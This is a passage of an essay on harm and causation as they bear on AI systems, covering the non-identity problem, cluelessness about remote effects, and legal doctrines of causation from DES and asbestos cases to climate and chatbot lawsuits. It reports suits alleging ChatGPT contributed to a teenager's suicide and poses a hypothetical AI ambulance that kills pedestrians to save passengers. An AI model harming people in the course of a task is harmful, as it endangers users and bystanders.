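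The proposal has more than one drawback. If William exists, so do countless larger compounds that include him, and Wilma harmed all of them too. The proposal also implies that people harm someone when they decline to create an extra happy person, because that possible person and somebody alive now form a compound. Johansson thinks the view deserves attention but doesn't accept it, because he doubts that merely possible people exist.

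### Wrong for some other reason

Parfit himself suggests that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This *same-number principle* does not require a victim, and it implies that the girl and Wilma should have waited. It does not cover choices that change how many people will exist. Adding up everyone's well-being would cover those choices, but it implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one, which Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*.

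Parfit tests the principle with two medical programmes, only one of which can go ahead. The first would treat pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise give their children a disability. The second would find women with a temporary condition that would give any child they conceived now the same disability, and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Each would result in 1,000 children a year without the disability instead of 1,000 with it. Cancelling the first programme would leave 1,000 children worse off, but cancelling the second would leave no child worse off, because the children conceived two months later would have been different children. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile and thinks the second would be better if it succeeded in a few more cases. A hospital system that counted only harm to particular people would choose the first even if the second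 succeeded in many more cases.

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that morality can require us to create lives with less suffering instead of different lives with more, while the happiness in a life gives us a reason that permits creating it but doesn't require it. This view avoids a general duty to create happy people, but it is unclear what it would imply about Wilma if Will's disease reduced his joy without adding to his suffering.

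An appeal to rights works best in extreme cases. In Gregory Kavka's example, a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and sell him as a slave for $50,000. The child would not have existed without the contract and has a life worth living, but the couple seem to violate his right not to be a slave. Parfit objects that people who are glad to be alive may waive such rights. He mentions a man, born when his mother was 14, who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The appeal to rights may also condemn too much. If a couple are slaves and cannot escape, any child they have will be born into slavery, yet it seems harsh to say they would be wrong to have one.

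Boonin accepts the conclusion that Wilma did nothing wrong. He thinks people resist it because a low quality of life usually means that somebody made a person worse off, and they forget that Wilma made nobody worse off. But many people who keep this difference in mind still think depletion is wrong. Boonin's view also makes it hard to object to the slave contract. Johansson suspects that either Boonin is right or those who appeal to impersonal reasons, such as Parfit, are right. If so, harm does not explain what is wrong in these cases, and an AI system told only to avoid harm would have no reason to advise Wilma to wait.

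### Broken glass in a wood

Parfit also gives an example of ordinary harm to a future person. Someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. If they had safely buried the glass, the child would have walked through unharmed. People usually think of the next generation this way, as a fixed group whose lives could go better or worse.

A more precise model might include the ten minutes it would have taken to bury the glass. Getting home that much later could have changed a conception that night and, over the following century, prevented this child from existing. If so, the comparative account implies that leaving the glass did not harm the child, although the glass cut the child's foot just as badly. That verdict is wrong even though it rests on a fact, just as it was wrong to excuse the arsonist because of the lightning. The causal account still counts leaving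 the glass as harm because the glass caused the wound.

Depletion raises the same problem on a larger scale. The policy harms millions of people according to a crude model, but nobody according to a better one. Parfit suggests that if we cannot find a better principle, it might be best to conceal the non-identity problem from whoever decides about nuclear energy. Officials who falsely believed that the same people would exist either way might be more likely to choose well. Designers could hardly rely on such concealment with an AI system meant to discover these facts itself.

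*Infinite utility* (2021) discusses choices that seem to affect the same people whichever option is chosen, but turn out to change who will exist. On Parfit's *no-difference view*, discovering this should not change how the options rank morally. A system could follow this view by comparing policies as if the same people would live under each. Its decisions about resource depletion would then be stable, but it could no longer explain them by saying that depletion harms particular people.

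The result can also depend on whether a system assesses its actions one at a time or together. Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, argues that a set of acts may harm nobody even though each act in it harms someone. Suppose a traffic system makes two changes, and either one is enough to make a driver miss the same green light. Because he gets home later, he and his partner conceive Clara instead of another child. Each change also adds exhaust to the street where Clara will grow up. Without the first change, the second would still have led to Clara's birth, and she would have breathed cleaner air, so the first change harms her. The second harms her for the same reason. But if the system had made neither change, Clara would not exist, so the two together do not harm her.

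### The utility of never existing

The formal measures of harm have the same difficulty. Suppose the default action in Richens and colleagues' formula is for Wilma to wait, Will's life has a utility of 10, and Liam's would have had a utility of 90. Calculating the harm to Will requires his utility in the outcome where Wilma waits and he never exists.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper on the long-term future, people who never live have no well-being at all, not even a neutral amount. Feit disagrees and gives them a level of zero. Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being without Being?*, reply that views like his face the "problem of the subject", which is how someone can have a level of well-being where they don't exist. The choice determines what the formula returns:

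| Utility of never existing | Harm to Will | Harm to Liam |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undefined | Undefined |
| 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |

If never existing has a utility of zero, Wilma does not harm Will, but she does harm Liam, who is never born. Counting Liam as a victim also implies that whenever having a child is the default, a couple who decide against it harm the child they don't have. If the formula leaves Liam out, Wilma again harms nobody. Setting the utility of never existing to 50 makes Will a victim, but it also implies that someone whose life is worth 40 would have been better off never existing, no matter how glad they are to be alive.

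A designer could avoid the problem by having the model track "Wilma's child" instead of Will or Liam. The harm would then be $90 - 10 = 80$. This is Hare's proposal in numerical form, and Parfit's objection still applies. A system that stores people by role, such as "the child at number 12", might use this measure without anyone having chosen it.

Beckers and colleagues' definition handles the broken glass better, because it lets you hold the child's existence fixed. If you imagine that the person buried the glass, the child walks through the wood unhurt. If the default is an uninjured child, leaving the glass harmed the child. The imagined situation is ordinary, since somebody else could have buried the glass.

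Applying the same method to Will means imagining that Wilma waits two months and still conceives him. The same egg and sperm would have to meet two months later, which is perhaps possible but is not what would have happened. The model's equations must still give an outcome for that case. Wilma harmed Will if the modeller enters "Will, in good health", but not if the modeller enters "Will, with the disease".

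Strict harm also depends on what would have happened with nothing held fixed. In that alternative, Will never exists. Neither does the child in the wood, if burying the glass would have prevented the child's birth. The modeller therefore still has to assign a utility to never existing.

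## How can an agent avoid harm when it cannot foresee most of what it causes?

Whoever left the broken glass in the wood could have guessed that somebody might step on it, but not how getting home ten minutes earlier would change who was born over the next century or what those people would do. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that most of an act's consequences are unforeseeable in this way. Shiller quotes his example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In about 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim and who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

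Angie need not be unusual in being Hitler's ancestor. A hundred generations back, his family tree has $2^{100}$ places, far more than the number of people alive at the time, so some people must fill many places. Shiller infers that most people of Angie's era who had any descendants in the twentieth century were Hitler's ancestors.

Lenman argued against consequentialism, which in a standard version holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarises his argument as follows. The foreseeable consequences of many acts are a tiny fraction of their actual consequences. If the actual consequences determine what is right, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because it too changed who would later exist. But he obviously did act wrongly, so consequentialism is false. An instruction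 to minimise all the harm one causes has the same problem, because a system could prevent every harm it foresaw and still not know whether it had reduced the total.

Shiller doubts that the effects last. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the chance of drawing any particular card afterwards. If two thousand years of chance events shuffled history in the same way, sparing Angie made Hitler's own birth possible but may not have made a tyrant like him any more likely. This argument works only if the laws of nature involve real chance and chance events are common.

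### Unknowns that cancel and unknowns that don't

It is tempting to reply that the good and bad effects nobody foresees will roughly cancel out. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, shows that they probably won't. Suppose an act has $n$ independent hidden effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The expected size of their total, $S_n$, grows with the square root of $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|S_n| \approx \sqrt{2n/\pi}$$

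With 10,000 effects, the total will typically be about 80 units in one direction or the other, far more than a foreseeable benefit of one unit.

Greaves argues that the expected values of unforeseeable effects cancel even though the effects themselves don't. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. This might lead, through a long chain of delays and conceptions, to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But for every story in which helping her leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The dictator therefore adds nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts, and the benefit to the old lady makes helping her the better choice. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it isn't a problem.

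Greaves's argument depends on some version of the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no more reason to believe one than another. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves accepts this but thinks some restricted version must be right, since medical statistics depends on one. She also thinks the matched stories about the old lady are a clear case for applying it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

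In *complex* cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides, but they aren't symmetrical, so symmetry can't justify giving each side a probability of one half. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators estimate how many young children the nets save from malaria. But those children will grow up and have children of their own, and lower child mortality also affects how many children other families have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be bad and that it would be good. Foreign money for health care may also make people less likely to demand health care from their own governments.

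### More than one set of probabilities

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should have *imprecise probabilities*. Instead of settling on one number, you keep a whole set of probability assignments, one for each way of weighing the evidence that you can't rule out. To see what this does to a decision, suppose the nets have a direct benefit of 10, and their knock-on effects will be worth either 100 or −100. If $p$ is the probability that the knock-on effects are good, the expected value of donating is

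$$10 + 100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 90$$

If the evidence allows any $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7, the value of donating lies anywhere between −30 and 50. Not donating has a value of 0.

Greaves considers three rules for such cases, none of which determines whether the donor should donate. A liberal rule allows any option unless some alternative is better on *every* assignment in the set, so it allows both donating and not donating. A restrictive rule allows an option only if no alternative is better on *any* assignment, so it allows neither. Under the third rule, there is no definite answer about whether either option is permissible.

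Even a large set of probabilities covers only the possibilities the agent has thought of. Someone planning a city's roads in 1900 could not have assigned a probability to phones sending drivers down side streets, because nobody had thought of it. A catch-all entry for "something else" doesn't help much, since the planner has no basis for judging whether it would be good or bad.

An agent might instead *bracket* the effects it is clueless about, setting them aside and deciding on the rest. For the nets, that leaves the children who don't die of malaria, so the donor should donate. This is close to how people already decide, but the result can depend on how the agent divides up the effects. Suppose a new timing plan for the traffic lights benefits the street where the child with asthma lives by 10 and sends lorries down two other streets. Depending on how drivers react, the effect on each of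 those two streets could be anything from −30 to 10, but the effects always add up to −20. If the system considers the two streets separately, it is clueless about both, so it brackets them and approves the plan. If it treats them as one district, it knows that the district's loss of 20 outweighs the gain of 10, so it rejects the plan.

### An argument for doing as little as possible

Greaves's reply for simple cases assumes that a hidden death and a hidden rescue weigh the same. But most people who think harm matters in its own right give more weight to a death they cause than to a rescue. MacAskill and Mogensen argue from four main premises that this extra weight leads to paralysis.

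1. Almost any everyday act, by changing who exists, eventually causes some deaths and prevents others. American drivers have three or four accidents in a lifetime on average, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. So roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal accident, and a trip to the supermarket that eventually changes the identities of thousands of drivers will have led to dozens of such accidents and averted about as many.
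2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. You may not drive over someone on a narrow path even if that is the only way to reach five people in danger from the tide.
3. Reasons to benefit people yourself are no stronger than reasons to let them be benefited. If you could save one person with the only vial of a drug, or leave it for someone who will save five with it, you should leave it.
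4. You have no more reason to expect unforeseeable deaths if you go out than if you stay at home.

Suppose there will be $N$ hidden deaths and $N$ hidden rescues either way. Count a rescue as 1, a death you allow as −1 and a death you cause as $-k$, where $k$ is greater than 1. The hidden effects of each option then come to

$$\text{going out: } N - kN = -(k-1)N \qquad\qquad \text{staying at home: } N - N = 0$$

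If $k$ is 2 and $N$ is 1,000, a trip to the supermarket is justified only if its foreseeable benefits are worth a thousand lives. By this reasoning, you should stay at home and generally do as little as you can.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for a dollar. A low total will save a life, and any other total will kill someone. Anyone who accepts the second premise should refuse to roll. MacAskill and Mogensen think that paralysis is an absurd conclusion, and that some part of the usual view of harm must therefore be given up.

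### Ways out and what they cost

Lenman thinks agents should ordinarily disregard consequences they cannot foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask how probable a consequence has to be before it counts as foreseeable. If the threshold were fixed, you could ignore a risk just below it, whether it was a risk of killing one person or a million. If the threshold falls as the stakes rise, the hidden deaths count again because there are so many. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adds that these deaths are foreseeable in one sense, because you know that somebody will die even though you can't tell who or when. If you knew only that a chemical would one day make a well poisonous, you would still have a strong reason not to pour it in.

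Most of the hidden deaths also involve other people's decisions, so one could say that harm isn't yours if it passes through someone else's free choice. But suppose an arms dealer could sell to a brutal dictator, who would otherwise buy the same weapons from a rival. The natural explanation of why the dealer should refuse is that he would be taking part in the killings, and this view rules that explanation out because the dictator chooses to kill. An agent could instead give such harms less weight, as Anthropic's constitution does with harms that Claude only facilitates, but each death would still count for something, and there are a great many of them.

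Unruh considers a permission to take everyday risks. You may use a gas oven although it could explode, because a ban on every such risk would take away your control over your own body and belongings. The permission does not extend to dropping stones from your balcony for fun, because you lose little by giving that up. But it covers only small risks, and whatever you do will almost certainly have somebody's death among its hidden effects.

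One could also deny that staying still merely allows harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have not merely let her die. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual for people. They are normal for a system that runs a city's traffic lights, which has no motionless option because leaving a light red holds cars at the junction just as changing it would. Unruh warns that this helps little, because an agent that does harm whatever it chooses should presumably minimise that harm, and minimising unpredictable harm to the whole future would be extremely demanding.

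MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept such demands. An act that aims to improve the very long-term future, for example by making a catastrophic pandemic less likely, may have expected benefits large enough to outweigh its hidden harms. On this view, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". The alternative is to drop or weaken the second premise, but then it is hard to explain why you may not drive over the person on the path.

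### Risks that stay the same for everyone

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes a narrower change. If an act does not increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In an example from her earlier thesis, Ann replaces a rock that is likely to fall from the rail of a motorway bridge with an identical one that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann has done harm, but she hasn't increased any driver's risk. Unruh thinks a trip to the supermarket is like this, since for any future person it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one.

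In another of Unruh's cases, an officer in charge of an urgent mass vaccination can draw on either of two stores. The same proportion of vials in each is contaminated. The officer picks the second store because it means less paperwork, and different people fall ill than if she had picked the first. Her choice seems permissible given the risks when she made it. Unruh allows that the people who fall ill may still have a claim to compensation, which would arise from what actually happened.

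MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to this kind of reasoning. A community might buy an AI-controlled ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone's overall chance of survival would go up, but buying the ambulance seems wrong. Unruh answers that an act must not increase anyone's risk in *any respect*. The ambulance makes each resident less likely to die for lack of treatment but more likely to be run over. This gives the right verdict, but somebody has to decide what counts as a single respect, and the ambulance would pass if "death after a road accident" counted as one.

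Of these replies, Unruh's requires us to give up the least, but it works only where the agent's ignorance is symmetrical. It doesn't cover the bednet donor, who can't say that nobody's risk goes up, or a traffic system that has learned that thirty more seconds of red will endanger one child's lungs and spare another's. For that system, the stronger reason against doing harm applies again, and the better its forecasts become, the more often it will find that every available plan raises somebody's risk.

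### Whether a more capable agent is less clueless

Better forecasts make some hidden effects foreseeable, but the gain can be small where errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten days, because $2^{10}$ is roughly 1,000. Predicting which child a couple will conceive would require tracking delays of milliseconds through the lives of strangers.

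MacAskill and Mogensen nevertheless call chaos theory a red herring. Small differences can have large effects even in systems that aren't chaotic, and chaotic systems often keep a stable overall pattern while their details vary. An AI might therefore predict how many people will die on a city's roads next year without being able to predict which people. It could then act on the total while its ignorance about individuals remained symmetrical, as Unruh's reply requires.

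An agent may be unable to foresee some effects because there is no fact about them to know. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) extends his doubts about counterfactuals to the remote effects of acts that nobody performed. An option such as "going to the pub" leaves open the exact millisecond of arrival, which might determine who is later born. A machine could avoid part of this problem by specifying its options more exactly than people do, for example by changing a light at a stated millisecond. But if the laws of nature are chancy, even an exact option won't settle what would have happened.

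A more capable agent will also discover effects that nobody had considered. Suppose a system studying the bednets finds a further effect, worth either 200 or −200, and the evidence allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 that it is good. This adds between −40 and 40 to the expected value of donating. If the two uncertainties are independent, the range widens from between −30 and 50 to between −70 and 90. The system is then less sure than the donor was whether to buy the nets, even though it knows more about them. More evidence can instead narrow the range, so greater capability can increase or reduce complex cluelessness. It can also turn simple cases into complex ones. For example, once a system has even a weak reason to think that longer journeys home lower the birth rate, the stories about a longer red light no longer match those about a shorter one.

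### A duty that an agent could follow

An agent can't comply with a duty never to cause harm, but it can comply with a duty about the risks it imposes. It can avoid raising anyone's risk in ways it can recognize from its evidence or could discover with a reasonable check. It can ignore unknowns that really are symmetrical. When every option raises someone's risk, it has to weigh the size of the risks against what people would lose if it didn't take them, as with the gas oven and the stones. It can also take precautions and help to compensate the people it harms.

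Where the unknowns are not symmetrical, the agent can rely on kinds of conduct that usually turn out well. Joanna Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for consequentialists* that, for statistical reasons, we can expect certain patterns of action to have better consequences than others, even though we don't know most of the consequences of any single act. A traffic system can't predict whether tonight's signal timings will lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it may still have good evidence that timings which reduce crashes and exhaust tend to leave people better off.

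None of this requires a new concept of harm. Someone who dies in two hundred years because a driver went to the supermarket loses as much as someone the driver runs over on the way. The driver's duty differs between the two deaths because the driver could do something about only one of them. Likewise, as a system's forecasts improve, new facts give it new duties.

But a duty not to raise risks still requires somebody to choose a baseline to compare them with. If they choose last year's signal timings, the system can leave a dangerous junction as it is forever without breaching the duty.

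## How has the law kept harm and causation workable as science advanced?

If a driver is hurt at the junction that the traffic system left alone, her lawyer will have to show that the timings caused her injury. Courts have demanded such proof for centuries, while medicine, statistics and climate science changed what people could know about causes. Court decisions are probably the longest record of people using one concept of harm while their model of the world improved.

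The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that courts in English-speaking countries divide causation into two requirements. Conduct usually counts as a *cause in fact* if it passes the but-for test. *Proximate cause*, which some lawyers call scope of liability, limits how far down the chain of consequences a wrongdoer's liability extends.

Suppose someone wrongly destroys the only life preserver on a tug, and a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To apply the but-for test, a court has to guess whether anyone would have thrown the life preserver in time and far enough. It also has to decide what to imagine in place of the wrongful act, since the life preserver might have been hanging on its hook, or heavy seas might have wrecked it anyway. This is the baseline problem again. Courts can still apply the test because judges and jurors tend to imagine much the same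 alternative.

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. England might not have beaten the Spanish Armada without timber from Scotland or Henry VIII's obesity, but nobody would list either as a cause of the victory. An AI system that could trace remote effects would find countless such conditions behind every injury, so it would need something like proximate cause even more than courts do.

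### Where the chain stops

Suppose a man puts a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing the blast will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and the guard dies. The bomber's act passes the but-for test, yet under the usual doctrine he did not legally cause the death.

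In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré traced such verdicts to everyday talk about causes. From all the conditions behind an injury, people pick out free, informed, voluntary acts and abnormal coincidences as causes. A later event of either kind breaks the chain of causation, so the stranger's choice makes the bomb-laying a background condition. A later act doesn't break the chain if the person acting was coerced, very young or insane, or if the first wrongdoer supplied the motive. As *Causation Outside the Law* explains, Hart and Honoré thought that the line between causes and mere conditions was often a matter of fact, not legal policy.

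Other courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, or whether the harm belonged to the risk that made the act wrongful. Suppose someone carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerine on a bystander's toe, and the bystander bleeds to death from the cut. Under the second test, the person who dropped it is not liable, because the danger was an explosion. But the bomber is liable under that test, because he foresaw the kind of death that occurred. Both tests fit badly with the old rule that you take your victim as you find him, under which someone who hits a man with an unusually thin skull is liable for his death.

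A foreseeability test can stay the same as science advances. Better forecasts let people foresee more, so verdicts change only because the facts about what people could foresee have changed. The test also means courts don't have to count the hidden deaths that troubled MacAskill and Mogensen, because no driver could foresee who would die two hundred years later as a result of a trip to the supermarket.

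Some limits came more obviously from policy. For a time, a railway whose sparks burned down a town was liable only for the houses they ignited directly, because judges wanted to protect a young industry from ruin. Advances in medicine weakened the case for another limit, the rule that a killing was not homicide unless the victim died within a year and a day. In 1994 Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man in Tennessee, and the man died fifteen months later. The state's highest court abolished the rule and upheld the murder conviction. In *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), the US Supreme Court let that decision stand, noting that medical advances had made the rule obsolete.

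### Two fires and one woodpile

In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive merged with a fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's timber. Either fire alone would have burned it, a case of overdetermination, so the but-for test would have excused the railway. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, but suggested that it would not have been liable if the other fire had started naturally. American courts now almost always hold the wrongdoer liable in that case too, a change that did not come from new knowledge about how fires merge.

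The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a general test that gives the modern result. Under his *NESS test*, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, even if the harm would have happened anyway. The railway's fire, the wind and the dry timber were together enough to produce the loss, but the wind and timber alone were not, so the railway's fire was a cause. The same reasoning makes the other fire a cause.

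If the railway's fire had arrived an hour earlier, the second fire would not have been a cause. Any set of conditions sufficient to burn the timber must include unburned timber, and none would have been left when the second fire arrived. The test gives the right answer here, but applying it requires knowing which fire arrived first, just as Halpern's model had to include whose rock hit the bottle. The test also relies on laws that make some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, so it would have trouble if physics were probabilistic.

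The commentary to America's Model Penal Code offers another test, under which courts ask whether the harm would have happened exactly when, where and how it did without the defendant's act. Each fire probably affected how the timber burned, so each is a cause. But at a fine enough level of detail, almost everything makes some difference, so an AI system with an extremely detailed model would conclude that a great many people in the area had caused the timber to burn.

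### When nobody can tell which cause it was

Courts in these cases knew which fires had reached the timber. Modern medicine has produced cases in which people know what kind of thing caused the harm but can't identify the specific source.

Drug companies once sold DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer. Judith Sindell could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills. Over thousands of claims, a company with a tenth of the market would pay roughly what it would have owed if every pill had been traceable.

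New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). As Wright and Puppe (2016) explain, it refused to let companies that had marketed DES for use in pregnancy avoid liability by proving that they had not harmed the particular plaintiff, because exemptions would upset the proportions in which the companies shared liability. A company could therefore have to pay a woman it was known not to have harmed. Wright and Puppe describe the scheme as second-best justice.

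*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) concerned men who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after breathing asbestos dust while working for more than one employer. Medical science could not establish which employer's dust had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that proof that an employer had materially increased the risk was enough to establish causation. In 2006 it added that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk, but Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within three months.

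American courts have often relied on a statistical threshold instead. Let $r_0$ be the rate of an injury among people who did not take a drug and $r_1$ the rate among those who did. The share of injuries among the drug's users that exceeds the normal rate is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1} = 1 - \frac{r_0}{r_1}$$

Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. When an injury also occurs without a drug, the chance that the drug caused a particular person's injury is more than half only if the drug more than doubled the risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), two children with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, which their mothers had taken for morning sickness. About one baby in a thousand has such defects even without the drug. A federal appeals court held that the children needed evidence of a rate above two in a thousand among babies exposed to it, and they lost because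 they had none.

The formula gives only a minimum for the true share, though. If a drug raises the rate of an illness from ten in a thousand to fifteen, the formula implies that it caused a third of the cases. But the drug might have caused all fifteen, if it also protected the ten people who would otherwise have fallen ill. A perfect study of the two rates could not rule this out, for the same reason that a perfect trial does not reveal how many patients a treatment harms.

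British judges declined to apply the doubling rule to mesothelioma. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a factory's asbestos had increased an office worker's risk by 18 per cent. By the formula, the factory accounted for $0.18/1.18$, or about 15 per cent, of her risk. The UK Supreme Court held her employer liable for the full damages, although her family would have received nothing under the doubling rule.

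Sick patients pose a further problem, because a doctor's mistake may cost someone a chance of recovery that was below one half to begin with. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama's doctor failed to detect his stomach cancer, and a jury found that he would have had a 37.5 per cent chance of surviving with proper care. He would probably have died anyway, so the doctor's negligence fails the but-for test as civil courts apply it. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts treated the lost chance as an injury in its own right and approved damages of

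$$0.375 \times \$875{,}000 = \$328{,}125$$

The House of Lords had rejected this approach by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a late diagnosis had cut a man's chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent. Both courts had the kind of statistics they needed, but they disagreed about whether a chance is something a person can lose. Matsuyama had died, which distinguishes his case from *TransUnion*, where the US Supreme Court refused damages for risk alone.

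### Whether judges use the ordinary concept

Knobe and Shapiro, in *Proximate Cause Explained*, describe an old dispute about what judges do when they apply proximate cause. *Formalists* hold that proximate cause is the ordinary concept of a cause and therefore an objective matter. *Realists* hold that judges first decide who should be responsible and then call that person the cause. Knobe and Shapiro think experiments on causal judgment allow a position in between. People's ordinary judgments about causes already depend on norms, as with the professor who took the pen, so a judge can sincerely apply the ordinary concept and still draw on norms.

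This explains why a stranger's malicious act breaks the causal chain more readily than a careless one. It fits the merging fires less well. Icard and colleagues found that when either of two causes was enough on its own, people rated a rule-breaker as *less* of a cause. That pattern resembles the old suggestion that a careless railway escapes liability if its fire meets a natural one, but judges have since moved away from that suggestion. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also objects that responsibility should depend on what really caused the harm, not on what most people believe about causes.

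### A share of a flood

Climate change combines most of these difficulties. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, lives below a glacial lake that may flood as the ice melts. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he asked it to pay 0.38 per cent of the cost of protecting his property, or about €17,000, because it had produced that share of global emissions. His original figure, 0.47 per cent, came from a study of industrial emissions since 1751, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Background on the Lliuya v. RWE case*.

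A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court applied a strict but-for test and reasoned that the risk of flooding would remain without RWE's emissions. In May 2025 a higher court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable for its contribution, but it still dismissed the claim because the danger to this particular house was too small. The court's expert had put the chance of a flood reaching the house at about 1 per cent over thirty years.

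Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) notes that the Hamm court never assessed climate attribution science, which estimates how much emissions contributed to a particular effect. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) adds that the court's remarks about liability are not binding. The case therefore shows that judges are willing to consider a claim that a company caused a small share of a risk, but not that they can trace a flood to a power company. Better climate models won't entirely settle a company's share, because the percentage also depends on whether the count includes all emissions since 1751 or only those released after companies could have known of the danger.

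### Software that harms its users

European legislators have tried to deal with causes that victims cannot inspect. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and includes medically recognised psychological harm in the damage its maker must compensate. Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a court must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. It must also presume the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

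The directive also fixes a baseline. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires, and a better product appearing later does not by itself make the older one defective. Without that rule, each new AI model could turn its predecessors into defective products. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought this date forward by a day.)

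The user's own act complicates causation in the American lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In their complaint, quoted in the Daily Journal, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed misuse of the product (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

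These arguments correspond to older doctrines. The earlier suicidal thoughts matter to the but-for test because they might mean that he would have died anyway. If he would not have died without the chatbot, those thoughts help OpenAI less, because a wrongdoer takes the victim as he finds him, including any existing vulnerability. On Hart and Honoré's account, a suicide breaks the chain of causation only if it is a free and informed act. A family can answer that a teenager in crisis does not act freely, or that the chatbot supplied part of the motive. Under a foreseeability test, the suicide may not break the chain if it is what the company should have guarded against.

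The Superior Court of California's February 2026 order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, grouped twelve suits against OpenAI. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because OpenAI says that strict product liability does not cover services. Apparently no court has yet ruled in these cases on whether the user's own act breaks the chain of causation. European courts will face this question in another form, because under the new directive the injured person's fault may reduce or remove a manufacturer's liability, while a third party's act does not reduce it. A judge would therefore have to decide whether a suicide can be a *fault*.

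OpenAI has made a different argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University, claiming that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Whether or not that claim is sound in this case, it will be harder to make as models get better at recognising what their users intend.

### Tracking causes or patching the rules

*Causation in the law* (Wright 2001) describes theorists who would drop causation and appeal directly to social policy, or keep the word only as useful rhetoric. Some of the legal record supports them. A claimant in London received full damages for an 18 per cent increase in risk, though under the Bendectin rule even a 90 per cent increase would not have been enough to receive any. Parliament took only a few weeks to change what asbestos employers owed, and it did so without any new knowledge about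 asbestos.

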